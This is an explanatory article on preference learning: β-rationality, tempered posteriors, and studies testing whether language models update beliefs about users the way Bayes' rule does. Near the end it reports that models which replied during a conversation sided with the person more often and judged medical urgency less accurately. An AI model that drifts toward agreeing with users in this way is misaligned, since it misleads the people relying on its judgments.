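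### When people neglect a feature they care about

Even within one type of feedback, a person may attend closely to some features and forget others. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) model this in *Robots That Know What to Ask* by giving each feature its own β. The probability of a demonstration is then proportional to

exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁ + β₂θ₂Φ₂ + …).

Suppose the owner's weights for clearance and squeeze are (2, −3), and they attend to squeeze with β = 1 but to clearance with β = 0.2. A robot that assumes β = 1 for both will converge on (0.4, −3), because under that assumption those weights predict exactly the same demonstrations as the owner's true weights and β values. Each further demonstration makes the robot more confident that clearance hardly matters.

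Their robot looks for neglected features by measuring how much each one varies between demonstrations. Someone trying to keep a cup upright will do so every time, while the cup's distance from a laptop may vary widely if they aren't thinking about it. A large variation could also mean the person doesn't care about the feature, so the robot names it and asks for demonstrations that take it into account.

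Twelve people tested this with a real robot arm. The researchers told them all four goals of the task and reminded them before each condition. A robot that already had an initial set of demonstrations then asked for three more, in one of three ways:

| How the robot asked | Change in the reward of the paths it preferred, as a share of the full range |
|---|---|
| With no explanation | −1.8% |
| After showing what it had learned so far | −1.6% |
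| After naming the feature it was unsure about | +2.1% |

In the first two conditions, the extra demonstrations made the learned reward slightly worse. The effects are small, but they came from real people who knew what the robot was supposed to do. Showing them the robot's behaviour didn't fix the problem, perhaps because they still had to work out which feature was wrong. The improvement in the third condition isn't due to the explanation alone, because the robot also assumed, only in that condition, that people had concentrated on the named feature. The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the result doesn't include any harm from naming the wrong one.

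### Weakening all the evidence equally

Statisticians have a more general remedy for overconfidence, called a tempered or power posterior. The learner raises the whole likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1:

P_w(θ | c₁, …, c_K) ∝ P(θ) × [P(c₁ | θ) × … × P(c_K | θ)]^w.

Unlike forgetting, this weakens old and new feedback by the same amount. In the example where the robot assumed β = 3 instead of 1, setting w to 1/3 solves the problem completely, because each answer again adds 1 to the log odds.

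Tempering doesn't help the robot in the kitchen. With w = 0.2, the log odds for "careful" rise by 0.09 per answer instead of 0.46, so the robot becomes certain of the wrong reward five times more slowly. With equal priors, its best guess after any number of answers is the same for every w above zero. Tempering wouldn't have helped the Independent learner in the two-armed robot study either, because it can't change which hypothesis a push supports. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) cites a proof that, as data accumulate, a tempered posterior's predictions converge to those of the maximum likelihood estimate. This holds for any w that stays within a fixed limit, so tempering changes the learner's confidence along the way but not its eventual predictions.

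A single w can't even correct every error in confidence. Suppose the robot reports a standard deviation of 0.1 for both the clearance and squeeze weights, but its typical errors are 0.1 for clearance and 0.3 for squeeze. Setting w to 1/9 triples both standard deviations, which is right for squeeze but three times too wide for clearance. Jewson describes methods that adjust the shape of the posterior so that each direction gets the right width. The corrected prior of Merker and colleagues, described in the previous section, also treats features differently instead of weakening everything equally.

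Choosing w is also difficult. One recent proposal is to use a posterior predictive check, which compares data simulated from the fitted model with the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that this check can't distinguish one value of w from another in the standard Gaussian linear model. The proof doesn't directly apply to learning from comparisons, which uses a different kind of model. But Kalman filters like Losey and O'Malley's rest on Gaussian linear assumptions, so it would be unwise to rely on this check when tempering one.

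| What is wrong | What repairs it | What tempering does |
|---|---|---|
| β is too high for all feedback | Fitting β | Restores the right confidence, if w is right |
| One type of feedback is noisier than another | Fitting β for each type | Weakens good and bad evidence alike |
| The person sometimes slips on obvious questions | Allowing for slips in the likelihood | Leaves the conclusion unchanged |
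| The person neglects a feature | A separate β for each feature, or asking about it | Makes the robot less sure of the same wrong weight |
| A push concerns a feature the robot lacks | Inferring β for that push, which limits the damage | Slows down wanted and unwanted learning alike |
| A missing feature goes together with a known one | Feedback from settings where they separate, and then a new feature | Slows the approach to the wrong reward |

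For the last problem, the robot has to check its predictions in each setting separately. The owner's answers look like coin tosses when both floors are combined, and a robot that inferred β would probably decide that it couldn't explain them. But the owner picks the slow path 73% of the time in the kitchen and 27% on the carpet. With 25 answers from each floor, that gap is nearly four standard errors. If the owner cared only about speed, there would be no gap, so the robot would have good evidence that something about the floor matters to the owner, though a designer would still have to work out that it was the noise.

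## Do language models update their beliefs about a user over several rounds?

The learners described so far store their belief as numbers. The grocery-carrying robot keeps a probability for "careful" and one for "hurried", updates them after each answer, and can then discard the answer. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, usually doesn't store probabilities like these. It produces its next words from the text of the conversation so far. Its trained weights stay the same from one message to the next, so anything it has learned about the user during the conversation has to come from the transcript.

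A language model could in principle compute the exact posterior from the text, since the posterior depends only on the feedback so far. But nothing in the model's design forces it to follow Bayes' rule. It may respond differently if the same feedback arrives in another order, or if its own replies sit between the pieces of feedback. Its belief is also harder to observe than an explicit posterior. Researchers can ask the model what the user wants, measure the probability it gives to each possible answer, or try to decode the belief from the network's internal activity. These methods sometimes give different results.

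### A flight-booking test with an exact answer

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses a task simple enough to compare language models with exact Bayesian inference. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, who then says which one they prefer. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. After each round, the researchers test the assistant without feedback on 100 new sets of three flights, where random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

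For each of the four features, a user can have a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference. That makes 5⁴ = 625 combinations, or 624 without the user who has no preferences. The Bayesian Assistant starts with equal probability on each of these 624 reward functions. Since the users never make mistakes, every choice rules out the reward functions under which another flight was better.

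Even this learner can't identify every user in five rounds. Some users always make the same choices because one's weights are exactly half the other's, which leaves 544 distinguishable users. But five choices among three flights have only 3⁵ = 243 possible outcomes.

| Assistant (B = billions of parameters) | Accuracy after one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |
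| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |

Most of the models improved little or not at all after the first round, and the smallest ones were barely better than guessing. Three of the larger models did improve, and Llama 3 70B gained 13 points, which was more than the human participants gained but less than the Bayesian Assistant's 23. The comparison with people is rough, because the participants interacted with only 48 of the simulated users, and the researchers scored them on the flights in the five rounds instead of the 100 new sets.

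All the language models in the table came out in 2024 or early 2025, before it was common to train models to reason at length in writing before they answer. Current models may do much better.

### Why the scores stop rising

To test whether a model learns slowly from each choice, Qiu and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B for 30 rounds instead of five. Its accuracy was no better and possibly slightly worse. Accuracy also didn't improve when they described the flights in plain numbers or told the model to think step by step.

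Gemma's stated beliefs help explain the failure. In one example, it kept giving high probability to reward functions that contradicted the user's earlier choices. When the researchers selected the sets of flights that should have been most informative, the Bayesian Assistant became almost perfect, while Gemma's accuracy stayed the same.

Gemma relied partly on its prior expectations about users. The more a user's preferences differed from them, the less accurate it was after five rounds. According to Google Research's summary of the study, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. The study's evidence that models assume this is mixed. Before meeting a user, Gemini 1.5 Pro expected them to prefer cheap, short and early flights, but Gemma 2 9B mostly expected no preference, except for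 fewer stops. Human participants also tended to assume that the user wanted the cheapest flight.

A model with a good prior can predict a user's choices well without learning from them. The researchers asked 500 people to state their flight preferences and then choose from five sets of flights. The original models predicted these choices well from the start, but didn't improve over the rounds. When the researchers limited the simulated users to preferences that real people had stated, Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to around 60%. In a test with ordinary users, a model could therefore appear to personalise its predictions when it is only predicting what most people want. People with unusual preferences would get poor recommendations and couldn't correct them by making further choices.

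### Knowing what the user wants, and acting on it

Besides inferring preferences poorly, Gemma has trouble applying them. When Qiu and colleagues described the Bayesian Assistant's posterior to it in words, so that it only had to apply the preferences to the new flights, its recommendations were no more accurate. The researchers then asked the model to state the user's preferences and had a separate program choose the flight that fitted them best. In simple tasks like this one, that worked better than letting the model choose.

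In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with film ratings. They tested seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each simulated viewer belonged to one of four types derived from real ratings. The model saw 50 ratings, one at a time, and had to work out the viewer's type and predict their rating of another film. The researchers replaced the film titles with anonymous labels so that the model couldn't rely on prior knowledge of the films.

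Larger models identified the viewer's type more accurately, but this didn't reliably improve their rating predictions. Predictions sometimes improved when the researchers told the model to assume the type it had identified as most likely. The models were bound to fall somewhat short of the Bayesian answer, because they had only the average rating each type gave a film, while the Bayesian calculation used the full distribution.

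To predict a rating correctly, the model has to account for its uncertainty about the viewer. Suppose it assigns an 80% probability to a type of viewer who gives a film five stars, and 20% to a type who gives it two. The expected rating is 4.4. A model that uses only the more likely type predicts 5, and one that ignores what it has inferred may predict 3.5.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied the same gap in games where a player must infer hidden information, such as an opponent's strategy, card or identity. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, released in 2024 and 2025. To estimate what a model had inferred, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the hidden information from the network's internal activity just before it made a move.

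In four of five comparisons, the probes were more accurate than the model's own statements about the hidden fact. In a repeated game with two possible actions, the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. A model may therefore have inferred more than its statements or actions reveal. However, the probes show only that the network contains this information, not that the model uses it as a belief.

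One version of these games resembles inferring a user's preferences, though the model faces an opponent rather than a user. The opponent was one of two types with different payoffs, and the model had to infer from the opponent's moves which payoffs they had. When the prompt stated how often each type chose each action, probes of the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. When the prompt gave only the payoffs, accuracy was much lower and sometimes near chance. In that case, the model also had to work out how a player with those payoffs should behave, just as a reward learner has to predict behaviour from each candidate θ.

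### Do updates weaken as the conversation grows?

Sobotka and colleagues also measured whether the models changed their beliefs by the right amount. For each new observation, they compared the change in the model's log odds with the change that Bayes' rule requires. In the example with the careful or hurried owner, each "slow" answer should add 1 to the log odds, so a model that consistently added 0.5 would update in the right direction but only half as far as it should. They plotted the actual changes against the correct ones across many games. The slope of the fitted line shows whether the updates are the right size, and the correlation shows how consistently they follow the evidence.

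In the repeated game, the beliefs decoded from Llama 3.1 70B started with a slope of about 1, so its early updates were close to the correct size, but the slope fell below 1 in later rounds. The correlation also fell to less than half its initial value, by the tenth round in this game and by the third turn in a poker game and a word game. The models' stated beliefs followed Bayes' rule less closely than the decoded ones at the beginning, and they also moved further from it over time.

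Forgetting could produce some of this pattern. If a learner with λ = 0.8 received answers from the careful or hurried owner, its slope would fall from 1 to about 0.8 and its correlation from 1 to a little over 0.8. The models' correlation fell much further, so forgetting at this rate can't explain the whole decline. Errors in the probes may also contribute.

Samanta and colleagues found what looks like the opposite problem in a coin-flipping task. The model saw up to 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias, and after each one it had to predict the next. With equal prior probability on every possible bias, the correct probability of heads is

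(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2).

With a uniform prior, the Bayesian estimate of the chance of heads after 15 heads in 20 flips is 16/22, or about 73%. Smaller models tended to stay too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100%.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the weakening updates in the games, because the larger models may have been less overconfident than they seem. The researchers treated the probability a model gave to the answer "heads" as its estimate of the coin's bias. But a model that correctly estimated the bias at 73% could still answer "heads" every time, since heads is more likely, and this measure would then put its estimate close to 100%. The same ambiguity could arise when a chatbot predicts which of two answers a user will prefer.

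Smaller models also gave visibly different predictions when they saw all the flips in one message instead of one per turn. Bayesian updating would give the same posterior either way. The difference shrank as models got larger.

A model's own replies can also affect its judgments. The benchmark includes two tasks in which a simulated person gradually describes a social conflict or a medical problem. When models replied along the way, they sided with the person more often and judged medical urgency less accurately than when they only observed the same evidence. These tasks concern blame and urgency rather than preferences, but an assistant learning what a user wants also replies between pieces of feedback, and its replies stay in the transcript. A sympathetic comment from the model provides no new evidence about the user, but the model may treat it as evidence.

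### Does the order of the evidence matter?

Sobotka and colleagues found signs that Llama 3.1 70B represents the beginning and end of an interaction differently from the middle. They trained separate probes to recover the opponent's move in each earlier round of the repeated game. In round 15, the first and latest moves were the easiest to recover and the middle ones the hardest. They compare this to how people remember the start and end of a list best, and suggest that an opponent could exploit this pattern in the model by cooperating at the start, cheating in the middle and cooperating again at the end.

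However, a move that is easy to recover doesn't necessarily influence the model's belief more, because the network could store the first move clearly and still give it the correct weight.

A direct test would present the same evidence in different orders. Suppose the owner gives three "slow" answers and one "fast" answer. A learner that treats the answers as independent should be 88% sure that the owner is careful, whatever the order. A learner with λ = 0.8 would be 72% sure if "fast" came last and 87% sure if it came first. One that gave too much weight to early evidence would be more sure if "fast" came last. Researchers would need to tell the model that the owner's preference doesn't change, since otherwise the model could reasonably give more weight to recent answers.

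### Teaching a model with educated guesses

Further training greatly improved the models' performance in the flight task. Qiu and colleagues tried two sets of training conversations, with ten five-round conversations for each simulated user. In one set, an assistant that already knew the user's preferences always recommended the right flight. In the other, the Bayesian Assistant made the recommendations, some of which were wrong. The table shows the models' accuracy after five rounds. The Bayesian Assistant's accuracy was 81%.

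| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian Assistant's guesses taught Gemma better than correct answers did, although the guesses were often wrong. Mistakes alone don't help, since Gemma reached only 45% when 40% of the recommendations in the training conversations were random errors. The prior behind the guesses mattered, but not enough to explain the result. Even when the Bayesian Assistant had a prior opposed to Gemma's own expectations, its guesses raised Gemma to 66%, compared with 61% from correct answers.

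A likely reason is that the correct answer often depends on things the model can't yet know. Suppose a robot has heard one "slow" answer from an owner who may be careful or hurried. The next answer has a 61% chance of being "slow", so "slow" is the best prediction. But if ten training conversations reach this point, there is about a 35% chance that "slow" is the true answer in five or fewer of them. The Bayesian Assistant would say "slow" in all ten, so its guesses show more clearly what to conclude from the evidence. With unlimited data, training on the true answers and training on the Assistant's guesses should lead to the same predictions, because the posterior gives the best predictions of the true answers.

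Training on flights also helped in other preference tasks. Gemma's accuracy at recommending hotels rose from 37% to about 53% after training on correct answers and 66% after training on Bayesian guesses. In a shopping task with real products and simulated customers, its accuracy rose from 54% to 61% with correct answers and 73% with Bayesian guesses. The shopping result is more useful because the range of possible preferences is too large and vague to list, and the researchers couldn't build an exact Bayesian learner for the task. For Qwen, though, the difference in shopping accuracy between the two kinds of training could be due to chance.

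With human users, the trained models did better than the Bayesian Assistant they had imitated. People's choices matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time. If each choice matched independently at that rate, all five choices would match 8% of the time, so a learner that rules out any reward function that conflicts with a choice would usually rule out the one the person had stated. In simulations, the trained Gemma was also more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant when users deviated from their best option between 10% and 60% of the time.

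Qiu and colleagues see this as an advantage of language models over explicit Bayesian systems. But the Bayesian Assistant wrongly assumed that people never make mistakes. The comparison doesn't include a Bayesian learner with a finite β, which might have kept its lead.

### Leaving the updates to Bayes' rule

If language models can predict what people typically want but don't learn enough from an individual's choices, one solution is to use them only for the prior. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) do this in *Agentic-Priors* for users who have not yet made any choices. They model human choices with the multinomial logit, which is the noisily rational formula with β absorbed into the weights.

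These weights have no natural units, so it would be hard for a language model to state them directly. The researchers instead ask it about trade-offs, such as how much a traveller would pay to save an hour. If the answer is 30 Swiss francs, a minute is worth half a franc, so the weight on a minute of travel time is half the weight on a franc of cost. For products without a meaningful price, the model rates each attribute on a scale from −100 to 100. A fixed formula turns the answers into the centre of a bell-shaped prior, which a Bayesian learner updates after each choice.

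The researchers set the width of the prior themselves because the model's stated ranges were far too narrow and had to be made about 16 times wider to be usable. If the right standard deviation for a weight is 1, the prior counts as much as four of the near-tied comparisons described earlier, each of which provides 0.25 units of information. A prior 16 times narrower would count as much as about 1,000 comparisons, so the user could make choices for months without changing the learner's estimate much.

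Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method on seven data sets of choices, covering transport, cars, beer and credit cards. Six came from surveys with hypothetical options and one from real trips in London. Before the learner received any of a user's choices, the language model's prior was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than a prior with no information. On most of the data sets, the language model's prior was nearly as good when the model was given no information about the user. Its value therefore comes mainly from general knowledge, such as what travellers usually pay to save time.

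They also compared the explicit posterior with a language model that read the user's past choices and predicted the next one directly. The direct method was never significantly better, and it was up to 18 points less accurate. This is the closest comparison of the two approaches on real human choices.

The advantage of the language model's prior shrinks as other data become available. For example, a company could build a prior from a survey of earlier customers' choices. The language model's prior did about as well as one built from six to 40 people, depending on the data set, when judged by how much probability each method gave to users' actual choices. It matched a survey of at most about six people in accuracy on all but one data set.

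A user's own choices also reduce the prior's influence. In the example with a standard deviation of 1, the prior has half the weight in the learner's estimate after four comparisons and about a sixth after 20. During those first choices, a good prior helps less if the user is far from the average. Someone who would pay a lot to avoid flying might get worse recommendations than with an uninformed prior until the learner has seen enough of their choices to correct its estimate.

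An explicit posterior still can't represent a preference the designer hasn't listed, such as a traveller's dislike of an airline after a bad experience. A language model can take that dislike into account if the traveller mentions it, but may not do so consistently in later rounds.
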